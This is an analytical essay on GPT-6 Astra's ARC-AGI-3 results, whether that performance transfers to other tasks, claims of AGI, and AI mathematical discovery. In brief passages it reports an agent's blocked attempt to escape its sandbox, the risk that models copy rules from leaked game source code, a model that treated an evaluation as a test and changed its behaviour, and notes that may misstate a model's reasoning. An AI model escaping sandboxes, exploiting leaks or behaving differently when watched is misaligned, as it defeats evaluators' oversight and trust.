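However, ARC Prize's chart of Astra's efficiency includes only levels that Astra completed, and the action limit excludes the slowest wins. ARC Prize also gives no test of whether a model "understands" a game apart from how it plays, so the claim is partly circular. Opus's run on ar25 is a counterexample. Opus had the right idea about level 1 at step 4, but its score implies that it needed at least 3.5 times the baseline to finish.

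### The limits of notes and programs as evidence

ARC Prize chose which of Astra's notes to publish. It quoted four, three of them from s5i5, and described one set of programs in detail. These examples show what Astra can do, but not how often it does it. A random sample of games, including any it failed, would be much more informative.

The notes may also not reflect how the model chose its moves, since a model could write a tidy explanation that leaves out most of what determined its choice. Astra's most successful runs are the hardest to examine, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness retains.

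Programs are better evidence because other people can run them and compare their predictions with the game. But more than one program can fit everything the model has seen. Suppose a guard walks back and forth along a corridor four cells long. One program makes the guard turn when it reaches a wall, and another makes it turn after every four cells. Both reproduce every frame until the guard enters a longer corridor. Rodionov's first system, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), favours the simpler program. This is a sensible way to choose between programs that fit equally well, but the simpler one can still be wrong.

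A program is also weak evidence of learning if the model copied the rules from the game's source code. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes earlier versions of its harness that left unintended sources of information accessible, and explains how Rodionov closed them off. NVIDIA's audit of its agents found no leaks and one attempt to escape, which the software blocked. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra had tried to break out of its sandbox.

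Even a correct set of rules might stop working after a small change. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day Astra was released, Gary Marcus called the robustness of its world models "THE key question" and said nobody knew the answer. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and he felt vindicated that an OpenAI model was building them. Because he had good reason to welcome ARC Prize's finding, his doubt about how widely it applies carries some weight, although he called his own assessment very tentative.

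Astra's scores provide some evidence of robustness. Later levels bring new layouts and mechanics, so a model that completes nearly all of them can't be relying on many misconceptions from level 1. But starting a new level gives a player a cue that something may be different. ARC Prize's analysis does not test whether Astra would notice if a rule it had learned stopped being true.

### Changing one rule during a game

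A direct test would be to change one rule mid-level, with no warning and no visible difference until the player took an action the change affected. In s5i5, for example, the control that lengthens the colour-14 part could start to shorten it. Any prior knowledge of the original game would then lead a model to expect the wrong result. ARC Prize's public games are open source, so outside researchers could make such changes.

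The test would need three groups of runs: one with the old rule throughout, one that switches from the old rule to the new one, and one in which the model starts at the point of the change, with the new rule and no earlier experience of the game.

Before each action, the model would predict the next frame. The score should count only cells that change or that the model predicts will change, because most of the grid usually stays the same. If a move changes 20 of the 4,096 cells, a model that copies the previous frame gets 99.5% of the grid right. Some runs should leave out the predictions, in case asking for them makes the model more careful than usual.

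After the change, researchers would count how many failed predictions the model made before it revised the rule, and check whether it kept the rules that were still true. A model that discarded all its rules would recover more slowly than one that corrected only the rule that had changed.

To measure recovery, let $A_c$ be the number of actions a player needs to finish the level after the change, and $A_n$ the number needed by a player who starts from the same position without earlier experience. The saving from earlier learning is

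$$R = 1 - \frac{A_c}{A_n}$$

If a newcomer needs 60 actions, an experienced player who needs 36 has a saving of 40%. An experienced player who needs 90 has a saving of −50%, which means the old theory hurt more than it helped. Players who never finish would need to be reported separately, since leaving them out would make recovery look easier than it was.

People should take the same test, because they might also keep using an old rule. Each model would need several runs under both harnesses. A second condition could change only the colours, to check whether a model fails because the rule has changed or because the game looks different.

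AutumnBench's change test covers part of this, since players have to say when a rule changes, but they know a change is coming and don't have to win under the new rule. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closer, testing whether agents that use a computer's command line remain reliable when their software environment changes. It also trains them to adapt better. If training on changed environments becomes common, game tests would need rule changes of a kind the model hadn't practised, or they would measure preparation again.

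## Whether success carries over to other tasks, and the claim of AGI

A model that copes well when a game's rules change might still be slow to learn tasks other than grid games. If ARC-AGI-3 measures general learning, models with high scores should also do well on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like it, and a new model that improves greatly on the games should also improve on those tasks.

### Separating learning from overall progress

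Newer models usually beat older ones at games, programming and law alike, so nearly any two tests will rank models in a similar order. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary increase with age.

A better check is whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict success elsewhere among models of similar overall ability. Statisticians can estimate this with a partial correlation. Let $x$ be a model's ARC-AGI-3 score, $y$ its score on some unrelated task that it has to learn, and $z$ its overall ability, such as an average over programming tests. If $r_{xy}$ is the ordinary correlation between $x$ and $y$, the correlation that remains after allowing for $z$ is

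$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose scores on the games and the unrelated task correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with overall ability (the numbers are invented). Controlling for overall ability reduces the correlation between the games and the task to 0.06 divided by 0.36, or about 0.17. Nearly all of the original correlation came from some models being better at everything.

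Two unrelated tests will rank two models in the same order half the time, and three models one time in six. Most public comparisons of Astra involve two or three models, so agreement or disagreement between two tests is weak evidence by itself.

### Results on other games

The other game benchmarks described earlier could show whether success carries over, but their published results come from older models. On gg-bench, Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their matches, while three models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) won 31–36% on average. On ARC-AGI-1, o3, which was also trained to reason at length, far outscored GPT-4o. General learning would produce this pattern, but reasoning at length helps with so many tasks that the pattern is weak evidence about learning in particular.

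Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did better than three frontier models on AutumnBench, and that giving the models more computation helped in only some of the benchmark's worlds. On AI GameStore, the best of seven models got less than a tenth of the human score on most of the games. Both results are consistent with the very low scores that models had on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. If Astra's gain reflects general learning, Astra should do much better than those models on all three benchmarks. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on them in one fixed harness would be a cheap and fairly direct test of this.

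Commercial games are less suitable. Pokémon FireRed dates from 2004, and a model has probably been trained on dozens of walkthroughs, so finishing it shows persistence and memory more than an ability to discover rules. If the harness supplies a map or finds routes, the model also has much less to work out itself. A recent game is a better test only if it came out after the model's training data ends. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, which is late enough to include discussion of Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out earlier that year. A model could also get most of what it needs from knowledge of the original Slay the Spire.

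Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a new record for the Standard harness, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that it did disappointingly on Vending-Bench. In this test, from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory. The model also identified the scenario as a test, and treated customer complaints and failing suppliers as possible traps.

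The memory trouble is relevant to learning, but the suspicion is not. A model that turns down good deals because it thinks someone is watching may still have learned how the business works. A low score on a second test can therefore have causes unrelated to whether learning carries over.

### Astra's unchanged score on a broad index

Three models that scored about the same on a broad index of AI tests scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3. The company Artificial Analysis compiles this Intelligence Index from a range of tests it runs itself. TNW reports that Astra first scored 61 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Of the two OpenAI models, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and it had also scored 61 on the index at its launch in July, according to *Claude Debuts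 Another Opus*. Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so the July and September figures may not be strictly comparable.

Astra's total did not change, but its results on individual tests moved a lot in both directions. Its hallucination rate on a test of knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, and its Elo rating on long assignments rose by about 80 points. An 80-point lead means that a judge would be expected to prefer the higher-rated model's work about 61% of the time. But Astra lost roughly as much on GDPval-AA v2, which Live Science describes as a test of workplace tasks in 44 occupations. It also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support for a bank, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. The result on long documents is a little surprising because Astra plays long games so well. Perhaps the Provider Adapter helped in the games by shortening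 the history before its length became a problem.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's own benchmark figures, which showed gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in mathematics, programming and other fields, because the two organisations used mostly different tests. Live Science presents them as contradictory. The independent index is a better guide to whether Astra improved across the board, since OpenAI chose which results to announce, and on the index Astra did not.

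This counts against the idea that Astra became better at everything, but less clearly against the idea that it became a better learner. Most of the tests in the index reward what a model already knows or can work out from the material it is given. They also give no extra credit for reaching an answer in fewer steps, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 measures. Artificial Analysis found that Astra needed only about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on software-engineering tests. That might be the same efficiency Astra showed in the games, which the index does not count. But Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens on the index as a whole, so any general improvement in efficiency is uneven across tasks.

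### Freelance work and robots

The Remote Labor Index gives models 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, and counts how many they finish to a standard a client would accept. The projects include design, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best system scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so not all of the rise is due to the models themselves.

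In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 20.8% for Astra (about 50 projects) and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (about 99). Fable 5.2 also scored about twice as high as Astra on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for Astra. The table includes other tests with scores for both models.

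| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo | 29.8% | 64.9% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 68.1% | 74.6% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 8.6% | 7.2% |

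The Standard harness ranks the models in the same order as every other test here except the legal one. The Provider Adapter puts Astra slightly ahead, but both models score so close to the maximum that the difference means very little. Someone who knew only the Provider Adapter scores would have expected the models to be nearly equal, yet one was twice as good with a robot arm. A saturated test may show that models have reached a certain level, but it is little use for comparing those that have.

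The companies' own comparisons also conflict on professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points ahead of the original Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments that take several steps. The original Astra and Fable 5.2 must therefore be almost level on that exam, although Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects. Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit in this comparison while the Remote Labor Index does not, which could explain some of the difference. Fable 5.2's result also left out nine of the 122 tasks, on which a fallback model was used. Both companies' comparisons may be accurate, though each company published the one that suited it.

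### Transfer or separate training

RoboDojo is the most interesting of these tests for transfer, because moving a robot arm has so little in common with writing software or playing grid games. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, and Fable 5.2, the next release, more than doubled that. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 is better at controlling robots "even on tasks it has never explicitly been trained to do". If so, the model has learned something general about robots. But the statement would still be true if Anthropic had trained it on many other robot tasks.

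Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) examines this with a method similar to the partial correlation above. Playground, which evaluates robot software, compared 21 language models' scores on 13 programming benchmarks with their ratings in its own index of robot control. The scores and ratings were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.81. That makes sense, because these models control a robot by writing code. Playground then fitted a trend to the models released before October and measured how far newer models were from it.

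On Playground's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above the trend predicted from programming skill, and Fable 5.2 scored 190 points above it. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival on the same benchmark by ten, so GPT-6.2 Astra's odds were about nine times what its programming skill predicted. Also accounting for its score on the Artificial Analysis index reduced the excess only to 362 points. Playground believes the companies have been training these models specifically for robots, but says its public results cannot establish the cause.

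Google's Gemini 4 Carbon makes Playground's explanation more plausible. Carbon is much better at programming than Gemini 4 Argon and scores 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's list, yet its robot rating is close to what the programming trend predicts. If the ability behind a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score also made a model unusually good at robot control, Carbon should be well above the trend too. One model isn't enough to confirm the explanation, and ARC-AGI-3 may now be too easy to distinguish Carbon from GPT-6.2 Astra.

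A test of transfer would ideally record how much a model improves with practice, as well as how well it does at the end. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a design that comes close. A model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and can keep only the notes and code it wrote. Then it faces ten new scenes, with changes to the room, the lighting and details of the task.

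Limiting the model to its own notes and code resembles the Standard harness, and changing the scenes prevents it from repeating a memorised sequence of movements. The final score still depends on both what the model learned during practice and what it already knew about robots. To separate them, researchers could run the same model on the new scenes without any practice and compare the two results. A model trained heavily on robots would score high without practice and might gain little from it, while a good general learner could gain a lot from a low starting score. If models that are efficient at ARC-AGI-3 also gained the most per practice session here, that would be much stronger evidence of general learning than high final scores on both tests.

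### The dispute of September 2026

At the news conference for Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the arrival of AGI to about that time, and said "it might be about this model", according to Live Science. This was a hedged claim about a future judgement, so no test result could have refuted it that day. It also left open which definition of AGI people would be using.

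In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model his organisation had ever tested. But on the same day ARC Prize wrote that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and that it had said so when it released the benchmark. It explained that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals. TNW quoted Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

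Now that a model has passed its test of learning, ARC Prize wants another test. It had said in advance that passing would not be enough to establish AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. It is more open to criticism for not saying what evidence would be enough. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. It is not obvious that a system must pass those to learn any human skill at a human rate, since most people never make a scientific discovery and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

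Gary Marcus asked how robust Astra's world models are. The mixed results above don't directly answer his question, because they measure finished work rather than the rules a model has inferred. But they give reason to doubt that success in the games will carry over to all other tasks.

Some later judgements have been more generous. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick had given it a wide range of challenges, including hacking some hardware, starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. "Jagged" means that the model is excellent at some things and unexpectedly poor at others that seem no harder. Whether a jagged model counts as AGI depends on the definition. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so a model with one serious gap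 would not meet it. OpenAI's covers most economically valuable work, so a model could meet it despite gaps, as long as they were not where most of the work is.

### Under ARC Prize's definition

Astra has met ARC Prize's efficiency standard for one family of skills. It learned the semi-private games in fewer actions than the median successful tester, at least when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize also expects an AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness, but Astra fell well short of that.

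The larger difficulty is that the claim covers "any" task. People learn to drive, speak a second language, look after a baby and run a shop, and some of these take years. No published test has compared Astra's rate of learning with a person's on such tasks. Astra would also have to retain everything it learned over months or years as stored text.

The results on real robots come closest to a counterexample. Playground found that the best language model fully finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Many of these tasks would be easy for a person using their hands, but a person who had to control the same arms by writing programs might do no better. Playground did not compare how much practice a person and a model would need, so its results show that models lack a skill but not how quickly they could acquire it.

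Under this definition, the claim that Astra is AGI is unproven, as Knoop said. The evidence covers too few kinds of learning to support the claim. It also doesn't clearly refute it, or show that Astra is a poor learner in general.

### Under OpenAI's Charter

The Charter's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work is easier to apply, and Astra fails it on the published evidence. Human professionals had completed every project on the Remote Labor Index, while Astra completed about one in five and Fable 5.2 about two in five, still less than half. The index also counts a project as complete if a client would accept the work, which is a lower standard than doing it better than a person.

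Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently get a perfect score on the benchmark's games without being good enough to do a particular office job. Epoch is only one employer, though, and others might have lower standards.

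OpenAI has not published figures that would show otherwise. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. OpenAI did report a result for GPT-6.2 Astra on a newer version, GDPval v2, where the model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK. This result compares the model with an older one, but the Charter's standard is a comparison with people.

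The verdict could be more favourable if "outperform" includes speed and price. An employer may prefer a system that does mediocre work in minutes to a person who does good work in a week, so a model could qualify for some jobs before it matches the best human work. But speed and a low price are worth little on the projects that Astra failed, because a client would have to reject the result. These tests also all cover work done at a computer. A large part of paid work is physical, and a system that finishes one in ten hard robot tasks is far from outperforming people at it.

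## Why solving set tasks does not establish open-ended invention

In freelance projects, robot tasks and benchmark games, someone has already decided what the model should do, but open-ended invention also requires finding something worth doing.

### Search without a fixed goal

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that aiming directly at an ambitious goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary early steps may look nothing like the goal. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, point out that natural evolution has no final objective, yet researchers who simulate it nearly always give their programs one.

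Suppose a program has to find a way for a robot to leave a maze, and the exit is just behind the wall of a dead end. If the program rewards robots for stopping close to the exit, it will keep sending them into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for stopping somewhere new. It keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and, according to *Agent Spaces* (2021), scores a new one by its average distance from the nearest ones in the archive:

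$$N(a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(b_a, b_i)$$

Here $b_a$ is the behaviour of robot $a$, such as the place where it stops, and $b_1$ to $b_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours so far. Lehman and Stanley used the square of the ordinary distance for $d$. With $k = 2$, if the nearest earlier robots stopped 3 and 5 cells away, the new robot scores (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. If both stopped where the new robot did, it scores zero. The search therefore keeps spreading to unexplored parts of the maze and may come across the exit.

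Novelty search works without a goal, but Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that a person must still choose by hand how to measure differences in behaviour for each problem. Woolley and Stanley gave people a larger role by letting them pick the most interesting behaviours from a screen. Combining these choices with novelty search found solutions significantly faster than novelty search alone, so human judgement of what was interesting added something the automatic score lacked.

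*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) questions whether open-ended search differs from pursuing a goal. It describes novelty search, when used to find a path, as essentially a variant of an older algorithm that has a goal. It also objects to examples such as Elvis Presley's signature sound, which Stanley and Lehman say arose from playing around in the studio. The musicians didn't plan the discovery, but they were in the studio to make music. This is a fair objection to defining invention as search without a goal. But musicians trying to make a good record still have to decide what a good record sounds like, whereas in a maze, what counts as success is already defined.

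### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what a system produces. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of an observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict each product from the earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over any randomness. The two conditions are:

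$$\text{Novel: for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t < t' < T,\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

For example, an engineer who has studied ten aircraft designs might predict the 11th with an error of 2 and the 30th with an error of 6. The sequence is novel because later designs are harder to predict for someone who stops studying at ten. It is also learnable if the error on the 30th falls steadily to 2 as the engineer studies the designs in between. The definition requires both patterns to continue throughout the sequence.

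Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why one condition isn't enough. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. One that keeps switching to an unrelated kind of static stays novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The choice of observer also matters. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and a being that knew far more about flight than we do would not find them new.

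AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is open-ended by this definition because it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones. But people had fixed the rules and aim of Go, so a system can meet the definition without choosing a problem. Open-ended invention is stricter because it requires that choice. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow, and doubt that playing against itself could lead such a program to new science.

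A fixed set of tasks also tends to run out of new things for an agent to learn. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variations in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. ARC-AGI-3 is also a fixed set, with 135 games that each have a last level.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that language models and similar systems were not open-ended, because they learn from a fixed dataset that an observer could in principle learn too. They allowed for an exception if a model keeps recombining ideas in its context and something outside it checks which results are valid. Several research systems in 2026 work roughly like that, so the 2024 argument does not settle whether they are open-ended.

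### The argument from fixed goals

The case against treating a high game score as evidence of invention has four steps:

1. The designer of a benchmark game fixes the rules, the goal and the sign of success before anyone plays.
2. A player can therefore win by discovering only what the designer already knows.
3. An inventor also has to choose the problem, form concepts that nobody has supplied, and judge the result without an answer key.
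4. A system could be poor at all three and still win every game, so a perfect score does not establish open-ended invention.

The claim about concepts is the most debatable. Astra wrote its own notation and programs for the games, so it formed concepts that nobody had given it. But ARC Prize deliberately builds its games from familiar notions such as objects, pushing and symmetry, and working out that a block opens a gate is a much smaller step than coming up with the concept of a gene.

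The argument also leaves open whether Astra can invent. Passing a driving test does not establish that someone can design a car, but some people who pass can design one.

ARC Prize accepts the limitation. When it published Astra's results, it described the games' mechanics and goals as "closed-ended". In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as "still well outside our reach". That judgement was about models that scored below 1% on the games, so it is weak evidence about later models.

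A player who works out the unstated goal of a game unaided has made a small discovery, but has not chosen the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this ability goal-setting, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" from the player's own drive and from cues in the game. That term is too strong, because a player who decided to arrange the blocks in a beautiful pattern instead would score zero. The level also ends when the player reaches the goal, which confirms a correct guess, and ARC Prize has checked that at least two people could find the goal in a single session. A scientist, by contrast, may work for years without knowing whether the problem has a solution.

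A reply that is harder to answer is that invention may just be modelling and search on a larger scale. An inventor builds an account of how some part of the world works, imagines a better state, and looks for a way to reach it. The painting paper takes a similar view of art, because an artist who has chosen to make a work then has an objective. If this is right, a model that gets better at unfamiliar games should also get better at inventing.

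Open-ended invention involves a much larger search than a set task does. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has at most seven actions, while a researcher can change the question, build a new instrument, or decide that a failed experiment points to something more interesting. Hughes and colleagues note that the rules of a game like Go make the search for new strategies manageable. Whether skill in a small, closed search extends to a large, open one is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from research.

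### Astra on 68 open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were still open. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Erdős and Bloom chose the problems, and a program checked the answers.

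Epoch AI let five models try each problem once, and ended an attempt when it had cost $300 or taken 72 hours. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 |
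| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 |

Astra could evidently solve problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, every time. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts, which is normal in research.

The 3% also depends on the format and the budget. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another of Erdős's problems in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a result that Lean's library lacked. A model that failed within Epoch AI's budget might therefore have had the right idea. It might also have found one with more time, since 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release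 by OpenAI.

These are substantial results, and some may involve new concepts. They do not test the ability to choose a problem, which is a valuable part of research, because Bloom had already picked 68 questions he knew were worth answering.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's larger release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to publishable results. This figure is rough because one family could cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found dull.

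The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of the results, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. A fixed procedure leaves less room for an expert to steer each proof. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the idea behind a proof was already in the prompt.

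Serious checking began after publication, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the errors in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

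About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model succeeds on deep problems or mainly on neglected ones.

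Lean's checks also have limits. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows why this review is needed. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

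### Who asked the questions

Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because some were very specific and others went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

If they are right, the release contains some evidence of an ability that ARC-AGI-3 cannot test. It would still matter how the model chose its questions. If it produced thousands and kept those it could answer, it would have selected questions to fit its methods, and OpenAI's staff would have judged which answers were significant. A record of every question the model posed, including the ones it dropped, would show whether it could recognise a good problem before solving it.

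An earlier set of results suggests how much the choice of question can matter. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, including whether algebraic objects called nonsofic groups exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved that these groups exist too, in ordinary chat sessions. He concludes that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. Both models had the advantage of being asked a question that somebody now knew to be within reach. Still, if they could have answered it all along, the missing step was asking the question, which a person did.

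Credit for the ideas is also disputed. One mathematician told Scientific American that two earlier papers show that people were not stuck on the problem of nonsofic groups, and that OpenAI overlooked those papers in its publicity. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A correct proof is evidence of invention by the model only to the extent that the model contributed the ideas.

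### Results that people cannot follow

By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is not open-ended for people who cannot learn from its output. Readers seem unable to learn from some of the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

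This may be a fault in the writing more than in the mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that was new and that people could learn from. It used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days people had used related techniques to solve other important problems.

In late October, OpenAI announced further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the disproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A committee of five physicists is holding back a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics until they are convinced it is correct. People posed both problems and will judge what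 the answers are worth.

### An enzyme and two machine-learning papers

Mathematics suits AI models because a program can check a proof. Research in other fields usually lacks such a check.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had chosen the problem and supplied at least some of the ideas. Anthropic claimed that Claude had helped, so both accounts could be true. Laboratory work can confirm that the enzyme system exists, but determining how much Claude contributed would require a record of what it was given and when.

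Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

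The original authors supplied the questions and judged the answers. They knew the subject well, though they may have preferred their own approach. The agents' work did not satisfy them, even though the problem had already been chosen. Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, and both models scored low on ARC-AGI-3. Repeating the study with Astra would show whether a model that is far better at the games also writes papers that researchers accept.

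### Proposed tests of invention

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge up to some past date and seeing whether it arrives at a theory that people found later. Researchers could also test models on sets of open problems, have experts judge long research projects without knowing who did them, or wait for ARC Prize's next benchmark.

| Test | Who chooses the problem | Who judges the result | How a system could pass without invention |
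|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge up to a past date | A tester who knows the later theory | The tester, by comparison with that theory | Hints of the theory in the training data or the prompts |
| Open problem sets | Experts | A checking program | An overlooked solution, or a known method applied with enough computing |
| Research projects judged blind | The system, if the testers allow it | Experts in the field | A well-written variation on published work |
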